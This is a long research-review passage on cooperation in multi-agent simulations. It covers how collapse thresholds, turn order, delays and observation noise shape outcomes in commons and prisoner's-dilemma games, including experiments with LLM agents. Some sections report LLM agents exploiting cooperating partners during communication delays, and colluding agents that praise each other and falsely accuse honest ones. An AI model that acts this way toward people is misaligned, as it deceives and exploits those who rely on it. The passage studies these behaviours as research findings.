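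Between 2 and 16 agents share a resource and choose at each step to extract, repair or wait. Agents earn points by extracting, which damages the resource, and lose points by repairing, which restores it. The run ends if the resource reaches zero. AnankeLabs calls the commons anonymous because agents cannot see one another's strategies, actions or scores. The two kinds of agent come from an earlier AnankeLabs experiment with a single agent. A maximizer always extracts, while a stabilizer repairs when the resource is below a set safety margin and extracts when it is above the margin.

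AnankeLabs reports that every group with fewer than half stabilizers collapsed, including all 32,000 runs with a quarter stabilizers, while survival became almost certain once their share passed half. A simplified calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each extraction destroys one unit of the resource and each repair restores one. When the resource is low, a group with one stabilizer and three maximizers loses two units a step and collapses. With two of each, repairs and extractions balance. If each repair restored two units, one stabilizer in three would be enough. The 50 percent threshold therefore depends on how much damage and repair the designer assigned to each action, and it needn't hold in other commons.

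The experiment may not have located the threshold precisely, either. The 32,000 runs in which a quarter of the agents were stabilizers are a fifth of the 160,000 runs in that phase, which suggests that AnankeLabs tried five mixes, 25 percentage points apart. In that case, the threshold could be anywhere above 25 percent, up to 50 percent.

The company then added outside rules to groups that had never survived. Every run survived with a 10 percent tax on extraction, half of which effectively went into repair. Every run also survived when access rotated so that only a quarter of the agents could extract at each step. The gap between maximizers' and stabilizers' scores was 290 points under rotation and 1,124 under the tax, but the average agent scored only 105 points under rotation, compared with 338 under the tax. Subsidizing agents' repairs did not save any group.

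Neither successful rule changed anyone's strategy. The maximizers still tried to extract at every step, so the tax worked only because it funded repairs, and rotation worked by blocking most of the extraction. A 10 percent tax may be a larger intervention than it sounds. In the simplified group of one stabilizer and three maximizers, it would have to undo two thirds of the damage from each extraction to keep the resource constant. Whether it can do so depends on how much repair each taxed point provides, which the designer also sets.

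### A null result that follows from the design

AnankeLabs calls the contrast between the tax and the subsidy its sharpest finding. It concludes that only interventions that physically restore the resource are useful near collapse, and it extends this conclusion to financial regulation, environmental policy and AI governance.

But the subsidy could not have worked in this simulation. A maximizer extracts regardless of its score, and a stabilizer responds only to the resource. If a subsidy only adds points to an agent's score, every agent acts as it would have without the subsidy, and the resource follows the same path. AnankeLabs states that its software produces identical results from identical seeds and settings, so each subsidised run would collapse at the same step as the unsubsidised run with the same seed. Thousands of runs confirm that the program works as written, but they provide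 no evidence about how subsidies affect agents whose choices depend on their scores.

A fair test of the subsidy needs agents that can respond to it. An agent that always chose the action with the higher immediate reward would switch from extraction to repair once the subsidy exceeded the cost of the repair plus the reward it gave up by not extracting. A smaller subsidy would still do nothing, but a larger one could save the resource by getting the agents to restore it.

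People do respond to rules that change only their payoffs. Jung (2025), in *Essays in Experimental and Health Economics*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants had to share part of what they took from a commons. The more they had to share, the less they took. The five fishers at the lake show why this can work. Without sharing, a fisher who takes one ton too many keeps the whole ton and later loses only 0.4 tons as its share of the damage. If everyone must put three quarters of their catch into a pot and divide it equally, the fisher keeps only 0.4 tons of the extra catch, 0.25 directly and 0.15 from the pot. The extra ton then brings no net gain, even though the rule adds no fish to the lake.

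### Agents that adapt

The same limitation applies to the results that look encouraging. In AnankeLabs' groups with equal numbers of both kinds, the maximizers earned the highest possible score of 1,000 while the stabilizers averaged −355. The resource lasted because the stabilizers kept repairing it at a loss. An agent that learned from its score would have good reason to stop, and if enough of them did, the group would collapse. Learning could also make the tax more effective if maximizers learned to extract less, or undermine it if agents found a way to avoid paying.

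A fixed-strategy simulation can't show whether adaptation will make the outcome better or worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a service with room for one to six of them. As a baseline, he calculated what would happen if each agent tried to use the service at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven. He compared this with groups of different small language models, in which each agent adjusted over time how far it followed its model's forecast of demand.

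These adaptive groups overloaded the service more often than the coin-tossers did when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but hardly ever overloaded it when it had room for more than 60 percent. They may have done worse under scarcity partly because they did not know the number of places or the size of the group, both of which are used to weight the coins. Simulating only the coin-tossers would not have revealed the reversal, since they overload the service at similar rates, in 32 percent of rounds when it has two places and 36 percent when it has five.

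## Turn order: when acting together or in sequence changes the result

Some simulated agents copy whichever neighbour is doing best, rather than following a fixed strategy or reasoning about their choices. Simulations of these agents provided the classic case in which turn order determined whether cooperation survived.

In 1992, Nowak and May published a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, a grid in which every cell holds one player. Each player is either a cooperator or a defector and has no memory of past games. In every generation, it plays its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, and a defector earns a larger amount, called the temptation. Neither earns anything from a defector. Each player then adopts the strategy of whoever has the highest total payoff among itself and its neighbours. All players switch at the same time,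 which is called synchronous updating.

Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting, often symmetrical patterns. *Robustness and fragility* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model, reports that with a temptation of 1.85, cooperators settle at around 32 percent of the population from most starting positions. Since the players have no memory and cannot retaliate, fixed neighbours alone seemed enough to sustain cooperation.

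Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that members of societies and ecosystems rarely act all at once. They reran the simulation on a grid of 99 by 99 cells, starting with one defector in the centre and cooperators everywhere else. With synchronous updating, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern, which was still full of cooperators after 217 generations. They then let at most one player update at a time, so that each responded to the grid as the previous player had left it. Although the average number of updates per generation was the same, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

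### Why switching together protected the cooperators

The payoffs show how acting simultaneously can help cooperation spread. When a straight border separates cooperators from defectors and the temptation is 1.85, a cooperator on the border meets six cooperators, counting itself, and three defectors, so it scores 6. A defector on the border meets three cooperators and scores 5.55. Every border defector's most successful neighbour is therefore a cooperator, so it switches to cooperating. If they all switch together, the border advances by one row and stays straight, so the process can repeat.

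If only one of those defectors switches, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators instead of three, and their score rises to 7.4. The best-scoring cooperator near them has only 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator sees the same scores and goes back to defecting on its next turn, so the border doesn't advance.

Updating players one at a time stops cooperators from spreading but does not stop defectors. The player at the corner of a square patch of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.25. Even a cooperator with no defectors around it scores only 9, so the cooperators next to the corner switch to defection whether they move together or in turn.

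The result also depends on the temptation. Izquierdo and colleagues describe a version in which the temptation is only 1.3, players don't play themselves and two defectors earn 0.1 each. The same calculation gives:

| Position of the defector | Its score (temptation 1.85) | Best cooperator nearby | Its score (temptation 1.3) | Best cooperator nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight border | 5.55 | 6 | 4.4 | 5 |
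| Beside a lone new cooperator | 7.4 | 7 | 5.6 | 6 |
| At the corner of a patch | 9.25 | 9 | 6.8 | 8 |

With the lower temptation, the cooperator is ahead in every row, so cooperation can spread whether players update together or in turn. In the simulation, more than half the players ended up cooperating, even though they updated in turn and chose at random 5 percent of the time.

### The reply, and tests with noise and partial synchrony

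Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, answered that their essential results also hold in continuous time. They reported that the results still hold when players are scattered irregularly in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer wins only with some probability.

Both sides can be right, because their claims differ in breadth. Huberman and Glance showed that the result that made the 1992 paper famous, with its constant share of cooperators and kaleidoscopic patterns, depends on players updating simultaneously and disappears when they update in turn. But cooperation itself doesn't always disappear when players update in turn, and it survives at a temptation of 1.3.

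Cooperation also depends on several other assumptions. Izquierdo and colleagues took the version with a temptation of 1.85 and changed one assumption at a time. Cooperation failed to emerge when players no longer played themselves, and also when mutual defection scored 0.1 instead of 0. Either change is enough to erase the cooperator's narrow lead on the straight border, where it originally scores 6 to the defector's 5.55. Without the game against itself, the cooperator scores only 5. With an extra 0.1 for each defector it meets, including itself, the defector scores 6.15.

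Random errors have a similar effect. When players chose at random 4 percent of the time, the share of cooperators fell from about 32 percent to about 15 percent. When they chose at random 5 percent of the time, the share was about 3 percent, and nearly all of those players were cooperating by accident. A player who defects by chance in the middle of a cooperative area scores 14.8, which gives all eight neighbours reason to copy it.

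Researchers have also studied partial synchrony, which lies between the two extremes. Each player updates in a given step with a fixed probability, which Fatès (2014) calls the synchrony rate in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*. At a rate of 1, all players move together, and as the rate approaches 0, they rarely do. Izquierdo and colleagues cite 1996 work by Mukherji and others in which cooperation fell abruptly, rather than gradually, once about 15 percent of players were out of step.

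A few stragglers can do this much harm because they end up touching more cooperators. Suppose every defector in a border row switches to cooperation except one. That defector now touches five cooperators and scores 9.25, the same as a corner defector. Its neighbours copy it, and defection starts spreading again from the row that had just switched.

Fatès reviews later studies that also found sudden changes. Grilo and Correia varied the synchrony rate gradually and saw cooperation change abruptly, while Saif and Gade found a jump between a population of defectors and a mixed one. Newth and Cornforth found forms of cooperation that appear only when players don't all act at the same time. So a simulation that works with perfect synchrony and with strict turn-taking may still behave differently between those extremes, where most real groups are.

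Huberman and Glance found that cooperation could be restored when players updated one at a time if they judged each other by out-of-date scores. The older the scores were, the more cooperation survived. This fits the payoffs at the border between cooperators and defectors. If the defectors beside a new cooperator don't yet register that their scores have risen from 5.55 to 7.4, they may still switch to cooperating, as they would have if everyone had moved together.

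### Activation regimes

When agents act one at a time, the designer also has to choose a rule for who acts when, which modellers call an activation regime. The agents may go in the same order every round, which can give those at the front a lasting advantage, or the program may reshuffle the order each round. The program may also pick an agent at random for every turn, so that in a typical round of a large simulation about 37 percent of agents never act and about 26 percent act more than once.

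Axtell (2000), in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems*, compared agents that each act exactly once per period with agents that act a random number of times, once on average. The group-level results were often indistinguishable, but in some cases they differed significantly, including in his own model of how firms form. *Timing matters* (Radax and Rengs, 2010) reports that this model closely matched data on the sizes and growth rates of American firms when activation was random, but that the relation between a firm's size and its growth was reversed when each agent acted exactly once per period.

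Radax and Rengs ran a similar comparison on two well-known models. In the first, the model of residential segregation, families move away from neighbours unlike themselves. Over 100 runs per setting, it hardly mattered whether every family moved once per round or the program drew families at random. In the second, Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma, agents move around, play the game with those they meet, reproduce if they do well and die if they do badly. Here the researchers also varied whether each agent completed all its actions before the next began, or all agents moved, then all played, then all reproduced.

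In the simplest version of Epstein's model, the schedule had little effect on the numbers of cooperators and defectors. Differences appeared when agents had a maximum age of 100 rounds, and they grew when the researchers cut the reward for mutual cooperation from 5 to 2. With a reward of 1, changing either aspect of the schedule caused the population to die out in almost all runs. But when half of all offspring had a randomly changed strategy, the schedule again made little difference.

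The growing sensitivity may come from scarcity rather than from the model's growing complexity, to which Radax and Rengs attribute it. Cutting the reward from 5 to 2 to 1, as they do, adds no complexity but leaves agents with less to live on, so a small change in who eats first can be fatal. The same change has little effect when the population is well above extinction.

### Where order made no difference

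Turn order makes little difference in some other networked games. Antonioni and Cardillo (2016), in *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions*, simulated 1,000 players, each of which could give up some of its score to fall into rhythm with its neighbours or wait for them to adjust. Players revised their strategies by the Fermi rule, in which a player picks one neighbour at random and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the neighbour's score minus the player's own and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. The level of cooperation was about the same whether all players revised together or one at a time, on each of three types of network.

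The results in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2012) let us trace this to the update rule. Antonioni and Tomassini simulated 4,000 players with eight neighbours on average and held the total number of updates equal. Order again made very little difference with the Fermi rule, and little difference with a second rule under which players compare themselves with one random neighbour. But when players copied the best scorer in their neighbourhood, as in Nowak and May's model, order mattered on the same networks. This time, updating in turn increased cooperation, to more than half the players on average in the prisoner's dilemma on networks built to resemble human acquaintance.

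The Fermi rule weakens the effect of turn order in two ways. First, it makes players respond less sharply to small differences in score. A border defector on the lattice has 5.55 points against 6 for the best cooperator nearby, but 7.4 against 7 if its neighbour has already switched. A player who copies the best scorer would always switch in the first case and never in the second. With the Fermi rule and a *β* of 1, the probability of switching only falls from 61 to 40 percent. Second, players look at one neighbour at a time, so they often miss a neighbour's change. This second feature may matter more, since Antonioni and Tomassini found little effect of order even at a *β* of 10, where players respond almost as sharply as those who copy the best.

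The effect varies in direction as well as size. In simulations on EvoLudo, a website of interactive evolutionary models, players on a lattice play the snowdrift game, in which a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. When players update their strategies together, they cooperate about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent in a population without fixed neighbours. When they update at different times, having fixed neighbours raises cooperation.

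Radax and Rengs borrow a distinction between weak and strong interaction, which doesn't seem to fully explain why some models are sensitive to turn order and others aren't. Interaction is weak if an agent can achieve its goal whatever the others do, and strong if it can't. The networked games above are strongly interactive, since every payoff depends on a neighbour's choice, but order made little difference under the Fermi rule.

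Turn order matters when one agent's action changes what the next agent observes or can obtain before it acts, and that change is enough to make the next agent act differently. Both conditions are necessary. Fatès gives the clearest example of the first condition failing: two cells whose neighbourhoods have no cell in common can update in either order, or together, with the same outcome. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) gives an example of the second condition failing. In the game without self-play, when the temptation is between 5/3 and 8/3, defectors cannot invade a solid block of cooperators at least three cells wide in each direction. If such a block stands alone among defectors, no player in or around it has a better-scoring opponent to copy, so the order of turns makes no difference.

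Even when both parts are present, the changes can cancel out across a large population, but they add up when the group is already close to a tipping point, as Epstein's agents were with a reward of 1.

### Five fishers and 30 tons

Users of a commons all draw on the same stock, so no two of them are as independent as distant cells on a lattice. Suppose the stock in the five fishers' lake has fallen to 30 tons, which makes the sustainability threshold 15 tons, and each fisher wants 10.

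| How the fishers are served | Catches in tons | Left in the lake | Next month's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, with requests fixed beforehand | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together, one ton at a time at random | about 6 each | 0 | 0 |
| In turn, and they stop when the total reaches 15 | 10, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 15 | 30 |

In the top two rows, each fisher asks for the same amount whatever the others do. Together they ask for 50 tons, so they empty the lake either way, and the serving rule only decides who gets the fish. If the program draws the order at random, each fisher has a three-in-five chance of getting 10 tons and so averages 6, the same as when the program hands out single tons. But handing out single tons spreads the catch more evenly, with most fishers getting between 4 and 8.

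*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the GovSim fishery so that, when requests exceed the stock, the program goes through the fishers in random order and gives each its full request or whatever is left. *Kant-Q* (2026) trains learning agents under GovSim's original rule, which assigns the fish one ton at a time to fishers chosen at random. This rule removes the advantage of going first, but agents still have an incentive to ask for too much. Two standard learning methods produced agents that each asked for 42 to 48 tons from a full lake of 100, which emptied it in the first month.

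In the bottom row of the table, the lake survives. The fishers still go one after another, as in the top row, but now each one knows how much is left and stops if the total has reached 15. The lake survives because the fishers have this information and are willing to act on it. Taking turns only makes the information available. Five fishers who chose at the same time and took 3 tons each would do just as well, but each would have to trust the others to do the same. A fisher who goes last doesn't need to trust the others, because they have already acted.

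Fishing in turn can also make matters worse. The first fisher may take all 15 tons, leaving the other four to choose between catching nothing and shrinking the stock. If the first two take 10 tons each, the third finds 10 tons in a lake that should have at least 15, and may no longer see any point in holding back. Unless the order changes from month to month, the same fishers always go without.

*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) calculates how much an agent can gain by moving early in a related game, in which agents contribute to a shared project one after another and see what earlier agents gave. In an example with three agents, solved by reasoning backwards from the last, the first agent contributes 0.267 and the other two contribute 1.000 each. The group passes the threshold it needs, but the first agent gives less because it can count on the others to make up the shortfall. This calculation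 assumes perfectly rational agents, and language models may not behave that way.

Evidence from repeated games is mixed. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) models players who act at different times and evolve strategies for responding to each other. It finds that cooperation is usually harder to evolve than when players act together, whereas earlier research had found similar levels of cooperation in both cases. Cooperation was more stable when the players' actions also changed the game they would face next, as a catch changes the lake. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) instead varies when individuals revise their strategies. When they revised one at a time, evolution still resolved almost all the dilemmas in populations of 1,000, but some remained unresolved in populations of 100.

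### Language-model agents and delayed replies

Computer networks add a delay between an action and its arrival, which simple turn-taking leaves out. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two LLM agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds of simulated time. Each second, an agent could cooperate or defect, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A change of strategy took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt described the delay and gave the agents only the goal of maximising their own reward.

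The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials for each delay, and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds. Both models cooperated most when there was no delay. Mutual cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell, and mutual defection hardly changed.

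Cooperation initially falls because an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 points a second instead of 3 until the other agent's retaliation takes effect. A 5-second delay gives it 10 extra points. One agent noted that its opponent hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of patience, and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues point out that people in an earlier experiment also cooperated less when they could only react slowly.

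The recovery at long delays is harder to interpret. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that slow retaliation also slows the chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation, so fewer occur. They built a simple program that usually plays tit for tat and otherwise defects with a probability that rises with the delay, and with suitable settings it produced the same U-shaped curve. Their explanation is therefore possible, but a short trial could have the same effect. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, the reply at second 40, and the answer to that reply only as the trial ends, which leaves hardly any time for a chain to form. The agents' history also covered only the last 15 seconds, so by the time a reply arrived, the defection that provoked it had dropped out of the record. Trials several times as long, with a longer history, would show whether cooperation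 really recovers.

The agents' assigned personality further limits how widely the result applies. Every agent was highly agreeable, careless and anxious, and the researchers link the quick return to cooperation after a defection to this agreeableness. The two-player game also has no shared stock and leaves no doubt about who defected.

No published experiment appears to have compared simultaneous with sequential harvesting by otherwise identical LLM agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) suggests why in its review of earlier work, which sorts LLM simulations into those where equal agents decide simultaneously and those where the designer imposes an institution such as sanctions or a negotiation procedure. Piatti and colleagues used only simultaneous harvesting, so their data cannot show the effect of turn order. Comparing GovSim with the version in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*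 would not isolate that effect either, because that version also adds public messages and a round of discussion before the first harvest.

*Physics of Agents* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible. Its LLM agents are connected in a network, answer a question and revise their answers after reading their neighbours' messages. In one version, all agents read the messages from the previous round. In the other, they update at random moments, so an agent that updates late in a round reads what earlier ones have just written. These agents don't harvest a shared resource, but the same two schedules would work in a simulation of fishing in a lake.

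An LLM agent's only information about the simulation comes from its prompt, which makes the experiment easier to design than it would be with people. The researcher can start with a version in which fishers act in turn without seeing each other's catches. Three further versions can then add each fisher's own place in the queue, then the amount of fish left, and finally a list of who took what. Comparing each version with the one before it would separate the effects of information about position, stock and the other fishers' behaviour.

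Existing software assumes that turn order matters only when it changes what agents can observe. *AI Metropolis* (2024), an engine for large LLM simulations, saves time by letting some agents run ahead of others. It can do this because agents far apart in the simulated world don't immediately see each other's actions. The same shortcut could change the results at a shared lake where agents can see the stock, because every catch changes what they all see.

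Readers can check for such effects only if researchers publish the schedule. *VISA* (2026), a format for describing agent-based models, requires researchers to state whether agents act together, in a fixed sequence, in a reshuffled one or at independent times, because the same behavioural rules can lead to qualitatively different outcomes under different schedules. *ODD+LLM* (2026) calls for the same in LLM simulations, plus a description of how each piece of information appears in the prompt. Commons researchers need to report both, because the experiment changes depending on whether the fisher who acts fourth reads the original stock of 30 tons or the 15 tons left.

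## Observation noise: what happens when agents misread each other

Even an agent with up-to-date information may misread it. A single misreading can lower the payoffs of two tit for tat players, who each copy the other's last move. Without errors, they cooperate forever and earn 3 points each per round. If player A once misreads B's cooperation as defection, A defects in the next round while B, who saw A cooperate, cooperates again. B then copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each player alternates between earning 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5 per round. A second misreading ends the alternation, but it is as likely to leave both players defecting, for 1 point each per round, as to return them to cooperation.

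To find the long-run average, let *e* be the chance that a player misreads a move and *p* the chance that a player cooperates in a given round. A player cooperates next if the other cooperated and it saw this correctly, or if the other defected and it misread that as cooperation. The chance of cooperation in the next round is therefore

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

This equals *p* only when *p* is one half. Each round, the gap between *p* and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so a lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. If players misread 1 percent of moves, cooperation falls to 75 percent after about 34 rounds and to 57 percent after 100.

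The two players' moves in any one round are independent, because each depends on a separate chain of misreadings. In the long run, the four possible outcomes are therefore equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin. Execution noise gives the same result.

### Generosity and contrition

Wu and Axelrod studied two remedies for execution errors, generosity and contrition. *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, a 2020 student paper by Gevers, explains the rules and tests them in a simulation whose agents need energy to survive.

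Generous tit for tat leaves some defections unpunished, 10 percent of them in Gevers's version. If two such players misread 1 percent of moves, they cooperate 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they never forgave. Forgiving a third of defections raises that to 98 percent.

More forgiveness would repair errors faster, but it would also reward defection. Suppose a player forgives a share *q* of defections. An opponent who defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. When the opponent cooperates again in the next round, the player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which leaves the opponent with 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − *q*), which is at least 2 only if *q* is no more than one third. Constant defection does better than cooperation only when *q* exceeds one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

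The limit on forgiveness depends on the payoffs. Gevers found that harsher environments favoured greater generosity, and one measure of harshness was how much energy an agent lost by cooperating with a defector. In the harshest setting it lost 2.5 units, and mutual defection paid nothing. By the same calculation, a player in that setting can forgive up to 60 percent of defections, because a defector who returns to cooperating has more to lose from retaliation. The calculation matches Gevers's simulation only approximately, since the agents there move around and play whichever neighbour is free.

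Contrite tit for tat instead keeps track of who was at fault. Suppose A defects by accident. A knows it was at fault, so it cooperates in the next round and doesn't retaliate when B punishes it. B sees A cooperate and goes back to cooperating too. This corrects the error quickly while still punishing every deliberate defection. Gevers found that contrite strategies did best when errors were frequent or there were more potential defectors.

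But contrition works only if both players agree on what happened. If A cooperated and B saw a defection, A has nothing to be contrite about. B retaliates, and A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. By then B considers the matter settled, so it treats A's defection as a new offence. The two then alternate defections, as players of ordinary tit for tat would, each believing the other started it. Unlike a delayed message, which is accurate when it arrives, a misreading gives B no later chance to discover the mistake. Generosity still helps, because a player can forgive without knowing whose error it was.

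### False accusations at the lake

Suppose the five fishers each take their sustainable 10 tons a month but see one another's catches with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 tons. To allow for the error, they punish only those whose catch appears to exceed 12 tons. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest catch still appears to exceed 12 tons about 16 percent of the time. The group therefore punishes at least one fisher who has done nothing wrong in 58 percent of months, and makes nine or ten false accusations a year on average.

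Raising the limit protects honest fishers, but it also protects those who overfish.

| Punish catches that appear above | Risk for one honest fisher | Months with a false accusation | Chance of detecting a 12-ton catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tons | 16% | 58% | 50% |
| 14 tons | 2.3% | 11% | 16% |
| 16 tons | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

A larger fine can make up for rarer detection. From a full lake, a fisher who takes 12 tons instead of 10 gains 1.2 tons after bearing its share of the later damage. With the limit at 12 tons, the extra catch raises the risk of punishment by 34 percentage points, so a fine of 3.5 tons would cancel the gain. With the limit at 14, the fine would have to be 8.8 tons. Honest fishers would lose an average of 0.2 tons a month to undeserved fines under the higher limit, compared with 0.56 under the lower one, but an unlucky fisher would lose most of a month's catch at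 once. If the penalty were expulsion and the limit 12 tons, only about one honest fisher in eight would last the year.

The group can do better by averaging each fisher's apparent catch over several months. Over four months, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 1 ton. With a limit of 12 tons, the group then wrongly accuses only 2.3 percent of honest fishers but still detects half of those who take 12 tons every month. Tit for tat can't use averages because it responds only to the last move. Averaging fails if the errors aren't independent, for instance when a faulty scale always overstates the same fisher's catch.

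### Language-model agents under noise

Several experiments have given LLM agents unreliable or incomplete information in different ways. The mildest change is execution noise, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using an early version of the method in which a language model writes a whole strategy in advance. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. They collected 25 strategies of each kind for every model and prompt style, and had the strategies play matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, the program reversed each move with a probability of 10 percent.

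With that much noise, two players who always intend to cooperate average 2.89 points a round, and two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. The models' cooperative strategies scored as follows when they played one another.

| Model and prompt | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game described directly | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, direct with self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, real-life scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
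| Claude, game described directly | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude, direct with self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude, real-life scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Claude's strategies did worse than tit for tat would have, except when the model first planned for a real-life scenario such as a trade negotiation. Willis and colleagues suggest that such scenarios helped it recognise that an apparently aggressive move might be an accident. Claude's strategies also often compared their running score with the opponent's. This may have hurt their performance, because a single accidental defection creates a 5-point gap that looks like exploitation.

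The researchers then let successful strategies spread through populations of twelve until only one attitude remained. When the prompt included self-critique and the attitudes started in equal numbers, Claude's aggressive strategies took over 16 percent of populations without noise and 37 percent with it. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. But noise also narrowed the differences in score, which gave chance more influence over the outcome. If all attitudes scored equally, the aggressive one would take over a third of populations that started with equal numbers, and two thirds of those that started with eight aggressive members. In most comparisons, noise moved the results towards those figures, so it may have weakened selection against aggression without giving aggression any advantage.

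*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used seven language models and much heavier interference. The game was a stag hunt, in which hunting stag earns 4 if enough players do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 2. In the main version, five agents chose in turn, and at least three had to hunt stag for it to succeed. The program secretly reversed some agents' choices and had the model write a plausible reason for each reversal. Later agents saw only the reversed choice and the invented reason.

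When the program reversed the choice of one of the five agents, the group succeeded in 97 percent of rounds. When it reversed four, the group succeeded in 12 percent, although the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 78 percent. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversals. For example, if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of them, only two stag hunters remain. The agents became more cautious as the reports got worse, but not cautious enough. With four of the five reversed, the honest agent earned an average of 1.44 per turn, but it could have earned 2 by always choosing hare.

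The public record correctly showed which actions counted towards the result, but it misled the agents about what the others had intended. In that respect the experiment is closer to execution noise than to observation noise, although Liu and colleagues describe it as corrupted communication. To isolate the effect of misleading reports, they propose a version that falsifies the record but carries out the agents' original choices.

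### Accurate information about the group only

Agents can also fail to coordinate when their information is accurate but covers only the group's total. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, tested this with a game in which players each submit a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players never see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn either exactly how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. They have up to 15 rounds to reach the target. Because they all share this goal, selfishness can't explain a failure.

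The researchers compared LLM groups with earlier data from human groups of 2 to 17 people. In groups of two or three, people needed an average of 9.3 rounds when they knew only the direction of the error and 4.3 when they also knew its size. Llama 3.3, answering without step-by-step reasoning, needed 9.0 rounds with direction alone and 11.3 with both. Still, in the smallest groups, all the LLM groups did better than the humans when the feedback gave only the direction.

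The LLM groups' main weakness was overreaction. Ideally, a group whose total is 30 too high lowers it by 30. Human groups corrected about 77 percent of the error on average, while LLM groups corrected about 139 percent and so overshot. Five fishers would make the same mistake if they learned that together they had caught 10 tons too many and each cut their own catch by 10 tons, reducing the total from 60 tons to 10.

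In the largest groups, 19 percent of people also simplified the problem by keeping the same number for an entire game, so fewer players were adjusting at once. No LLM agent did this in any condition. Maini and colleagues used training to make a small model switch numbers less often. The models they compared with people date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less.

### Reputation and gossip

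Information about other individuals is more useful when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents play a donation game in which one agent can give up a small payoff so that another gains a larger one. No pair meets more than once, so the recipient can't return the favour, and the donor benefits only if other agents hear about the donation and reward it later.

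Six of the eight models tested never donated when they had no way to hear about others. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, donated in 36 percent and 8 percent of rounds. When the researchers then let each recipient publicly praise or criticise its donor, donation rates rose to between 60 and 100 percent, depending on the model.

In this gossip, agents occasionally praised a defector or criticised a cooperator. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping agents who repeatedly defected. This caution matters because one strategy that Zhu and colleagues use to prove that cooperation can last helps only agents who have never defected. If 1 percent of reports were false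 accusations, only 37 percent of honest agents would still have a clean record after 100 reports about each.

The large improvement was relative to having no information about strangers, so it doesn't show that errors in gossip are harmless. Measuring the harm from errors would require a third group with accurate reports. Zhu and colleagues tested a poorer signal by replacing the messages with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models still did worse when they had one. In a sentence, an agent can describe what happened and how serious it was, which gives the agent reading it more to judge by.

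### Removing information altogether

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, removed information from the prompt instead of corrupting it. Fifty agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each had one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types. The prompt included what had happened in an agent's earlier games with a neighbour and how much the agents around it had cooperated in the last round.

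When Qiu removed information about the neighbourhood, the share of links on which both players cooperated fell from 48 to 24 percent in a regular network. In three other networks, it fell from 37–46 percent to about 24 percent. When Qiu removed the history in separate two-player games, the cooperation rate stayed at 49 percent.

These figures count different things, so they don't show that neighbourhood information matters more than history. The first is the share of links on which both players cooperate, and the second is the share of single moves that are cooperative. If two players each cooperate 49 percent of the time, independently of each other, both cooperate in 24 percent of rounds, which is the level the networks fell to. Without neighbourhood information, the agents seem to have behaved much as they did in pairs, which agrees with Qiu's explanation that the network then becomes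 a set of separate two-player games. Knowing about the neighbourhood raised cooperation above that level, perhaps because the agents conformed to what they were told others were doing.

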